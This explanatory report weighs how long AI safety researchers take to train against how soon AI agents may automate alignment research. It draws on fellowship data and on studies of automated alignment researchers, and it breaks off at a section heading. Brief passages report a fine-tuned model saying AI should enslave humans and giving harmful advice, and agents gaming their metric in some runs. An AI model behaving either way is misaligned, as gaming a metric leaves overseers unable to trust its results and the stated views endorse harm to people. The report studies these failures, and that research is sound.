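# Training new AI safety researchers when AI may soon automate alignment research

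## Why does the time it takes to train a researcher matter?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The field is young and small, and its organisations have put much effort into finding and training newcomers. That training takes at least months and often years. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do parts of the research. Anyone deciding whether to enter the field, or to fund others to enter it, therefore has to ask whether people who start now will be ready before AI systems do most of the work.

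### Alignment research and field-building

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small extra dataset. It contained 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code, doing so more than 80% of the time on test tasks. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans, and some harmful or illegal advice. On a chosen set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

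The researchers then looked for what in the training had caused this. They trained one comparison model on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of these models went wrong in the same way. The third had learned from identical code, so the code alone could not be the cause. The team hypothesizes that the apparent intent behind the answers made the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a follow-up study, reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

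A project like this involves having the idea, building the dataset, running the training, designing the comparisons and judging what the result means for models in everyday use. Some of these tasks take people much longer to learn than others, and AI systems are taking them over at different speeds too. Other alignment research involves no experiments. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places most of the field on a spectrum from experiments on current models to mathematical and conceptual work about future ones.

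Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, is the work of bringing people into AI safety and training them. It includes courses, fellowships, university groups, careers advice and the grants that pay for them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate from two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026).

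Bergal, who works on that team, starts from what people in the field call the multiplier argument. If you spend some time getting an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their life, the friend's career will usually be worth more than the research you could have done yourself in that time. This depends on the friend having a career's worth of useful research ahead. If AI systems take over most of the research within a few years, field-building adds only the research the friend does between finishing training and that point, so the length of the training matters a great deal.

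### The path into research

The usual path has six stages, though some people skip stages. 80,000 Hours, for example, says strong software engineers could apply for some research posts straight away. Most people begin with an introductory course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is a typical one. It is an eight-week reading group on how models learn, the evidence that they can be misaligned and the main technical approaches, with no work outside the weekly meetings. BlueDot Impact, which has trained more than 10,000 people across its programmes since 2022, runs another, *Technical AI Safety*.

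Newcomers next learn technical skills. ARENA, a course in London, taught machine-learning engineering from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. Newcomers then join a mentored fellowship, where they work on a real project under an experienced researcher. The autumn 2026 cohort of MATS, a leading fellowship, ran from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London. Fellows can produce important research. MATS lists Daniel Tan as its fellow on *Emergent Misalignment*, the earlier paper in which Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the insecure-code result.

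A reading group, a skills course and a fellowship of these lengths would take about 23 weeks if done one after another. The later stages have no set length. Junior researchers usually carry out studies that somebody else designed, and getting a junior post can be slow. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire. Employers therefore look for candidates who need hardly any supervision, and few beginners qualify.

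The next stage is independent research, in which a person picks questions and sees them through without regular guidance. Many people learn this in a PhD, which takes four to six years. The last stage is setting an agenda, which means deciding what a whole group should work on. Both stages require research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) explains that taste comes late because people learn fastest where feedback is fastest, and a badly chosen question may look fine for months, while broken code fails at once. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also mentors MATS fellows, tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and to leave taste for later.

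The training lag, or L, is the time from a person's recruitment to their first research contribution worth more than the help they needed to make it. The definition counts help because supervision is scarce. If a fellow publishes a paper after forty hours of a mentor's time, and the mentor could have done something better with those hours, the lag is not over. The lag may end during a fellowship for an experienced engineer and well into a first job for somebody else. It also depends on the kind of contribution, since running another person's experiment well takes much less preparation than choosing a good experiment.

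### What it would mean for AI to do the research

The automation date, or T, is the date from which AI systems do most alignment research with little human labour. Nobody knows when it will come, and a single date is a simplification because automation happens task by task. "AI does alignment research" can mean that a model labels data for a human team, or that it decides what the team should study.

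*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes two kinds of automation. In "pipeline automation", AI systems carry out a procedure that people have designed. In "research automation", they take over the research process, including coming up with ideas. For example, in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, researchers can settle how to describe the inputs that activate an internal feature of a model, then have an AI system write such descriptions for as many features as they like. Inventing an entirely new way to break a model into parts is research and, according to the post, will be very hard to automate.

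Both kinds come in degrees. A pipeline starts with simple protocols, and in its most advanced form AI agents do even the narrow conceptual work while people steer and verify. The post divides research automation into levels. At the lowest level, AI systems help with small chores, such as extending a list of examples. They then complete well-scoped 30-minute projects, though their own ideas are mostly useless, and later four-hour projects, when their ideas are hit-and-miss. At a higher level, they handle loosely defined projects of eight hours or more and have pretty useful ideas. At the highest, they work for months, make almost all the decisions and have ideas as good as a leading researcher's. A system at the highest level would clearly bring about T. A system at the four-hour level could save a research team a lot of labour and still leave it with plenty to do.

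The insecure-code project involves both procedure and research. Repeating the training on twenty other models and scoring the answers would be a procedure, which an AI system could carry out if it were given the dataset and the questions. Thinking to ask a model trained on bad code about its wishes or its views on humans takes research. So does seeing that a version of the dataset in which the user requests the flaws would separate the effect of the code from the effect of the intent behind it.

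Measurements suggest that AI is advancing faster at writing up research than at coming up with ideas for it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scored AI research systems on how closely their choices matched those in human research. For generating ideas from the literature, the mean score was 0.29, even when only the best idea per paper counted. For writing up a paper from existing findings, the lowest score was 0.58, for organising information. A choice that differs from the human one is not necessarily worse, so the low score for ideas does not prove that the ideas were bad, but it does show that we can infer little about how well a system starts a project from how well it finishes one.

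People also cannot always tell whether the work is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hard-to-supervise tasks, whose results even experts cannot reliably check. One such task is judging how much evidence a large body of tests provides about a new model's safety when the tests share assumptions and may all be wrong in the same way. In the early stage of automation that the paper sketches, AI agents optimise against measures of alignment, build test environments and monitor models, while people set the targets and make the overall judgement of safety. In the later stage, the agents invent new measures and research paradigms, and increasingly put together the safety assessment too. By then T has passed, on any ordinary reading, but people still evaluate results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does with the research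 it pays for.

### The argument and the replies to it

L and T both start on the day a person enters the field, so T is the time from that day until the automation date.

1. A newcomer needs time L to become a useful alignment researcher.
2. AI systems will do most alignment research from time T onwards.
3. Once they do, a person who has only just finished training can add little to the research.

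A recruit will contribute little if their training takes longer than AI takes to automate the work they are training for. If training takes three years and the work is automated in two, the recruit is ready a year too late. If training takes two years and automation takes three, the recruit has one useful year. Training time varies between people and time to automation varies between tasks, so the conclusion may hold for a first-year student who hopes to run standard experiments but not for an engineer who needs only a few months of preparation.

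The worry goes back at least to June 2022, when Leong warned in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* that time might run out for field-building before it ran out for research. In a comment on Bergal's March 2026 post, one reader guessed that perhaps half of the people entering AI safety over the next year would permanently lag behind frontier AI systems in research ability.

The conclusion may not hold if L is shorter or T is later than the pessimists assume, or if trained people stay valuable after T.

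Those who think L is short can cite people who became useful quickly. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, though it says others may need several. A commenter on Bergal's post likewise said that many people went from first engagement to useful work in under a year, including some university students. These reports cover people who succeeded, so they don't show how long a typical entrant takes. Records that follow whole cohorts would be better evidence, as would experiments on whether AI tutors and coding assistants speed up learning or lead to a first useful piece of work sooner. Beginners may not benefit most from these assistants, since Teichman's interviewees found senior engineers far more effective with AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing.

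The case for a later T rests on what AI systems can do in alignment research today, how fast they are improving and what forecasters expect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and analyse results with little human direction, could already beat experienced people's one-shot ideas for reducing failures that benchmarks measure. This result is much weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise. Many forecasts are about AI research in general, and alignment research could lag behind it. Lermen (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would run with no human involvement by the end of 2028. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026)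 forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research gets clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insight. That forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain.

The remaining reply is that L may exceed T, but that this doesn't matter so much. Someone will have to direct the AI systems and judge what they produce. Teichman's interviewees expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical execution and more for research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to orchestrate AI systems. David Demitri Africa (2026) goes further, arguing that the field should stop funding implementation capacity and invest in researchers with good taste, whose value rises as execution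 gets cheaper. Human work done before T may also stay useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even unfinished lines of research help, because AI systems can continue them better when people already understand them well. One could test this reply by looking at which tasks still go better with a person involved, and how skilled that person has to be.

That last point is a problem for newcomers. Researchers develop taste and judgement late in their training, so a recruit who relies on staying useful after T cannot also rely on the short L of someone learning to run experiments. The relevant L is the time it takes to develop good judgement, and people who started quickly are weak evidence of how long that takes. One commenter under Bergal's post says that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from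 helping others understand AI and what is at stake. If so, the argument about L and T may be sound but leave out most of what field-building achieves, though it still applies to anyone who enters the field to do research.

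## How long does it take to train an AI safety researcher?

There is no agreed point at which a safety researcher counts as trained. It could be when they make their first useful contribution, when they can work independently, or when they can set a research agenda. Records from MATS suggest that most fellows publish something within about a year, though many arrive with years of technical education. Independence usually takes longer. The standard training for it is a doctorate in computer science, which takes a median of 5.7 years in the US. Evidence on how long it takes to become able to set an agenda comes from only a handful of careers.

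### The first useful contribution

Most of the evidence comes from mentored fellowships, which are short. More than 80% of MATS fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months after the ten-week programme, so a typical fellow stays for eight to fourteen months in total. Astra, a fellowship at a research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic staff mentor engineers and researchers on safety projects, lasts four months.

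The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) takes less time. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 remote, part-time projects, each lasting three months and typically taking 5 to 20 hours a week. That is 65 to 260 hours, or at most six and a half weeks of full-time work. SPAR does not require research experience, and many of its successful participants had none.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has the best figures on how soon fellows publish. It counts the publications of 382 fellows from five successive programmes. Fellows in the sixth programme had had about two years to publish, and those in the ninth about six months. MATS ran two programmes a year at the time, so fellows in each programme had had about six months longer than those in the next.

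| MATS programme | Approximate time to publish | Fellows | Fellows with at least one publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 2.5 years | 51 | 33 (65%) |
| Sixth | 2 years | 75 | 57 (76%) |
| Seventh | 1.5 years | 73 | 56 (77%) |
| Eighth | 1 year | 96 | 57 (59%) |
| Ninth | 6 months | 87 | 12 (14%) |

If the programmes were otherwise alike, the typical fellow first publishes between six months and a year after starting. About a quarter of fellows in the sixth and seventh programmes had published nothing that MATS tracked. In the sixth programme, 31 of the 33 fellows who stayed for an extension published, compared with 26 of the 42 who left after the main programme. But mentors have to endorse an extension, so stronger fellows were more likely to get one.

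In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. Papers at leading conferences take longer. When MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 20 of the 43 respondents from the fourth to sixth programmes (47%) reported one, compared with 15 of the 63 from the seventh and eighth (24%). Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

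Fellows who publish may still need more training, because they may have needed a lot of help with the work. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. In a January 2026 posting for applicants, Anthropic said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results have got worse, because the two measures differ slightly and the newest fellows have had less time.

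Some of this work is at the front of the field. Both of Anthropic's 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers came at least partly out of the fellowship. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the April experiment as a Fellows study, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner also credit the programme in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A few months can evidently be enough for some people to contribute to important research when experienced staff help choose the question. It is unknown how much the staff could have done with the same hours.

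MATS (2026) reports that mentors' ratings averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four programmes, and that roughly 25% to 35% of fellows counted as high quality. The lag had probably ended for that group by the time they finished, but it is hard to say whether it had for the others.

### Independent research

The best records of training time are for doctorates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, surveys new doctorate recipients. According to its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, 1,772 people received US doctorates in computer science in 2024. The median time to the doctorate was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 from the start of graduate school and 8.0 from the bachelor's degree. The median age was 30.4.

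These figures leave out everyone who gave up. But they may overstate how long it takes to become an independent researcher, because doctoral students also take courses and teach, and some work independently well before they graduate. The length of a doctorate is still a useful yardstick, though people in the field disagree about whether newcomers should still do one.

Fellowships aim to help people become independent researchers sooner. MATS expects fellows to pursue their research with high autonomy by the time they begin an extension, after about three months. It awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work such as a research plan and a poster. But several employers Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 wanted longer to assess candidates. They said a three-month project is often too short to distinguish truly independent researchers from people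 who do well only under close supervision.

Two entry requirements give a rough idea of when the field starts to trust people. To compare human researchers with AI agents, Chen and colleagues required participants to have at least a year of technical AI safety work and a paper on one of the study's problems. The 28 people they recruited averaged 2.5 years in the field. SPAR, which needs mentors who can supervise beginners, asks for the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar (*Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*). Neither requirement tests whether someone can work independently, but one to three years of training seems a fair guess for people who enter the field with strong technical skills, and closer to the length of a doctorate for those without them.

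### Setting an agenda

No comparable cohort figures exist for setting an agenda, so the best available evidence is the careers of people who have done it. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* profiles several. Joseph Bloom was a fellow in the fifth programme, in the winter of 2023–24, and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, wrote a paper that won an award at a leading conference the following year, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups of fellows. Jesse Hoogland's interest in how AI systems develop during training grew out of a fellowship. It led to two conferences and then to a new research agenda, and Hoogland now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues that agenda.

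The fastest of these people went from fellowship to leadership in about three years or less. That is closer to a minimum than an average, because MATS chose them from 631 participants to advertise the programme, and some already had relevant experience. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, had worked on a PhD in machine learning and done independent alignment research before joining MATS, and Bloom had maintained a widely used software library for interpretability.

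MATS also reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. This is a useful upper-end figure, but founders may be selling a product or running a training programme, and people who set important agendas may do so inside existing organisations. The figure also doesn't show how long the other 90% would need.

### Three months or several years?

Some people who know the field well give much shorter times. An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people about careers in reducing AI risk thinks that people from many backgrounds can pivot within three months if they are efficient and driven. The commenter on Bergal's post reported many cases of useful work in under a year. Leong, by contrast, assumed in a 2022 post that a member of a local group would need five years to become a capable researcher.

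These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things as success. The adviser was writing about how to enter AI safety, which includes policy and operations as well as research. Someone who spends three months learning the basics, doing side projects and winning a fellowship place has pivoted into the field but has not yet produced any research. A typical MATS fellow takes another six to twelve months to publish, so a first publication would come nine to fifteen months after starting. The adviser also says that people without much relevant experience may first need about a year in another job to build their skills. "Useful work" in the comment is broad too, and could include organising events or helping a policy team.

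Jobs are in one way better evidence than publications, because an employer who pays and supervises someone presumably expects their work to be worth more than the salary and supervision. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles, and Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety full time.

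But people doing such work have not always been judged good enough to hire by an employer. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, and well over a third of those were doing it independently. Only 46% of alumni replied. If none of the others were doing alignment research, the true share would be 36%. MATS's more recent figure for all alumni suggests that this assumption is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the result of such a survey can depend on who answers.

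Selection matters more than survey response rates in interpreting MATS's outcome figures. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made around 120 offers. Its outcome figures exclude the roughly 2,000 people it turned down. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28% of the 1,296 people who completed applications for the ninth programme were already at doctoral level and another 36% were at master's level. Among the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 20% had a PhD and 40% had a master's degree. A new PhD graduate who publishes an alignment paper six months into a fellowship has typically had eight years of education and work since their first degree.

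Fellows have also usually begun learning about AI safety before they arrive. MATS tells applicants that they should already know the main models of AI risk, and Constellation has sought people for Astra who had already done another fellowship, such as MATS. Such fellows began training well before the programme, so the time from fellowship to publication leaves out part of their training.

The short estimates can still be right for the people they describe. The lag starts when someone enters the field, so it excludes the years an engineer has already spent in industry. Field-builders can reasonably expect useful research within about a year from many experienced engineers and recent PhDs, but not from first-year undergraduates.

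Training programmes have had limited success in predicting who will learn quickly. MATS compared people's applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive programmes, everything in the applications together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did. Some of this weakness is to be expected, since everyone admitted had already passed a demanding selection. Even so, funders cannot assume that everyone whose place they pay for will learn quickly.

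### The shortage of mentors

Even people who learn quickly need a supervisor. Teichman's interviewees, who came from funders, think tanks, AI companies, government bodies, and non-profit and for-profit safety organisations, described a shortage of supervisors. Money does not quickly solve this shortage, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

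Employers have become extremely selective because they want people who need hardly any supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentored fellowship therefore helps newcomers get hired as well as learn, but it means they need a mentor's time before they can work with little supervision.

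MATS's *Summer 2026* announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Filan's *MATS Mentor Selection* reports that in an earlier programme, the median fellow shared a mentor with just one other person. Giving each mentor many more fellows would probably make the training worse, since alumni in the 2024 survey generally got least from mentors who had little time for them or little experience of mentoring. Support staff can take over some of the mentors' work, but the gain so far is small. After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor said MATS's research managers had enabled them to get 10% more done.

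Fellows also learn from one another, which takes none of a mentor's time. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. SPAR's remote projects also stretch the supply of mentors, who can take part for as little as two hours a week. But employers still want to hear from somebody senior who has seen the candidate work.

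The shortage of mentors lengthens the training lag. Suppose 200 people a year finish their basic training and want a supervised place, but mentors can take only 100. If better teaching cut basic training from a year to six months, everyone would be ready for a mentor six months sooner, but mentors would still take 100 people a year. The field would gain no extra researchers, and people would spend the time they saved waiting. In reality, employers choose the strongest candidates instead of the first in line, so some people get a place quickly and others never do. Faster learning would help the field as a whole only if it reduced the supervision each person needs or produced new mentors sooner.

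AI coding tools may have made mentors' time even scarcer. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that how they work had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features unaided. Senior engineers get more from these tools because they notice when code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors let bad design through, and somebody has to rewrite the code later. If that is typical, a senior engineer now produces more in an hour than before, so each hour spent on a trainee takes away more engineering work. These are impressions from interviews, however, and Teichman did not measure anyone's output.

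Employers also expect the kinds of researchers they need to change. MATS sorts researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an established agenda, "Connectors" create new research paradigms, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and help others put research to use. Technical organisations now strongly prefer Iterators, but most interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers is already growing, especially in governance. Consistent with this, organisations expect demand for junior technical work to fall and people skills to matter more.

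Jobs turning safety research into working products at the leading AI companies are already largely closed to newcomers. The work includes, for example, reducing a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. It takes the skills of a senior software engineer, and nobody can practise it outside those companies, so they mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff.

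If the employers are right, the jobs that require the least training will become scarcer. Someone starting now would then have to aim to work independently or set research agendas, which would take several years instead of one. This forecast comes from a small number of interviews, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its similar 2024 report were.

Interviewees suggested several ways to get people hired sooner. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but leave little time for research. Others wanted mentors to write structured assessments of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, or fellows to practise on the large shared codebases that companies use. For governance work, interviewees favoured placements inside government, because candidates with strong technical skills often did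 not know how policy gets made. These measures would reduce waste in hiring, and fellows who had practised on large codebases would need less help in their first jobs, but none of the measures would quickly add many senior researchers.

### Starting a new programme

All of these times assume that a programme already exists. Starting a new one adds a delay, which Leong illustrated with a hypothetical local AI safety group. Its founder spends two years developing a solid set of activities and another two expanding the group, which then runs for five years. Members take five years to become capable researchers, then do five years of effective research. The last members would finish that research nineteen years after the founding. Someone who joined once the activities were solid would become a capable researcher seven years after the founding.

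Leong made up the figures to illustrate the problem. One commenter doubted the longest of them because many leading safety researchers seemed to have done strong work almost immediately or after about a year. Programmes can also start faster than Leong supposed. MATS began in late 2021, and Hobbhahn and Hoogland were fellows in its third programme about a year later. Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and had taken more than 200 within two years of starting.

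Both fellowships had advantages that a new student group lacks. Anthropic could ask its own researchers to be mentors, and MATS recruited people who were already close to doing research. A similar programme founded today might show its first results around the end of 2028, allowing a year to start and another year for its fellows to publish. A group that recruits undergraduates and needs Leong's seven years would produce its first capable researchers at the end of 2033.

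## How much alignment research can AI do, and how soon will it do most of it?

AI agents can already do much of the work of improving a score that people have chosen, which is one part of alignment research, but they are far worse at deciding what to score. Forecasts of automated research, or of automation more broadly, range from 2027 to 2040, and nearly all either leave out alignment research or treat it as part of AI research in general. If the early dates are right and alignment research is automated just as soon, the first researchers from a student group founded today would be ready several years too late.

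### How an automated alignment researcher works

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are language models that run in a loop, with tools for reading papers, writing code and training other models. The company tested them in April and August 2026. The August agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's own models, and worked in teams of five. Each team had to fix one fault in a small model, such as a tendency to give in when a user insists on something false. Chen and colleagues set up the loop like this:

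1. Four other agents search the literature and write a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method they find.
2. Each of the five agents reads the survey and the team's results so far, ranks a few possible methods and writes up its favourite as a short paper. It does this before it has any results, so it can't invent a rationale afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
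4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agent sees the scores but never the test questions.
6. The agent posts its result and code to a forum and a leaderboard, where the others can build on them.

The agent then starts a new session with a file of notes on what it has tried. The team stops after 48 hours or when its scores level off. The agents made more than 150 attempts on deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

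Before the loop starts, people choose the fault, decide what would count as fixing it, and check each benchmark by hand, reading roughly 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. The agents depend on this work because they need a score to raise.

Inside the loop, agents seem to do best with little instruction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that early versions of the April agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they had no set procedure. The sequence took them straight from a plan to a full training run. Without it, they ran a small test of an idea first and started the full run only if the test went well.

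### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The April study tackled the open problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do. Nobody can experiment on this directly yet, so as a stand-in, researchers have a weak model label some examples and train a stronger model on those imperfect labels. They want the strong model to end up as good as if all the labels had been correct. In the main experiment, the models had to tell which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and the strong student had four billion.

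The measure is the "performance gap recovered". The gap is the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the pairs right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. A student that reaches 70% using only the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. On the made-up figures above, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

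The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would also have put in only 112 hours. The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which makes it easier to fit a method to one test. Even so, published methods mostly scored around 0.2 on these problems, so 0.97 is a large advance on this dataset. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them.

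The methods did not carry over reliably to other tasks. The researchers applied two of them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The top-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

The researchers also tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 in the experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The method compares the teacher's labels with the student's initial predictions, estimates which labels are probably wrong, corrects them and trains the student on the result. In this test, the model's initial predictions about the replies gave too weak a signal to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those predictions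 poorly, so the idea may still work, but finding out would take more time.

### Fixing faults that benchmarks measure

The August study was closer to the everyday work of an AI company. The agents worked on ten known faults, including deception, making up facts and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the new training closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they could not do well by improving two benchmarks and neglecting a third.

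This measure is harsher than the one in April because its ceiling is a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach however well it is trained. The April ceiling was a level the student had reached with correct labels. The 0.97 and the August percentages are therefore not comparable.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. A group of 28 people supplied ideas for seven of the ten faults. On deception, ideas from six experienced researchers in that group closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85% on average across several runs.

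Those two deception figures exaggerate the agents' lead. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did, while the agents could fail and adjust more than 150 times. The figures also compare the agents' best attempts with the average human idea. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human idea for deception at only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and they add that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' results.

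The study is better evidence about speed and cost. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on the model's general abilities.

That check was loose. Anthropic reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in Chen and colleagues' detailed results, scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop passed the check because it was within the margin of error of a small test. Ten drops in ten runs are unlikely to be chance, though, and a careful researcher would want a bigger test before using these methods.

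The August study also made more progress with a full-sized model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. The test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another and a judge scores the result. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

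This is the best evidence so far that agents can do alignment work on models that people use. It comes from a single audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks. In some runs of both studies, the agents gamed the metric instead of solving the problem.

### Whether the agents needed people's ideas

In April, agents did better when people gave them direction. The researchers assigned each of nine agents a different, loosely worded line of research and let nine others choose their own. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Those with directions continued to explore a wider range of approaches, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

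In August, Chen and colleagues found no measurable difference in performance between 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The most likely explanation is that the April directions supplied variety, which mattered because the published methods were poor and a good one might have come from any approach. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, most of them clustered around the same few approaches and the agents did much worse. In August, the agents already had good published methods to refine. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single published technique. Across the ten faults, how widely the agents explored was unrelated to how well they did.

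The August agents also saw human ideas even when no one assigned them one, because their runs normally began with a survey of the literature. In one run on sycophancy without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. So the study does not show that agents can do without human ideas. For well-studied faults, though, one more idea from an experienced person seems to add little to the published literature, and a newcomer's idea would presumably add less.

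### Choosing what to measure

Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations, the tests that agents work towards. Current models are bad at designing them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

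AI models do better at smaller decisions. In a comparison by Anthropic, reported by gentic.news, the best model's choice of what to do next beat a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Picking the next step in a project is much easier than picking the project, but both take research taste, and a gain of 13 percentage points in five months is fast.

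Slow feedback could also hold agents back. The agents made more than 150 attempts at the deception task because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took a day, five agents could make only ten in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

### How long a task AI can finish

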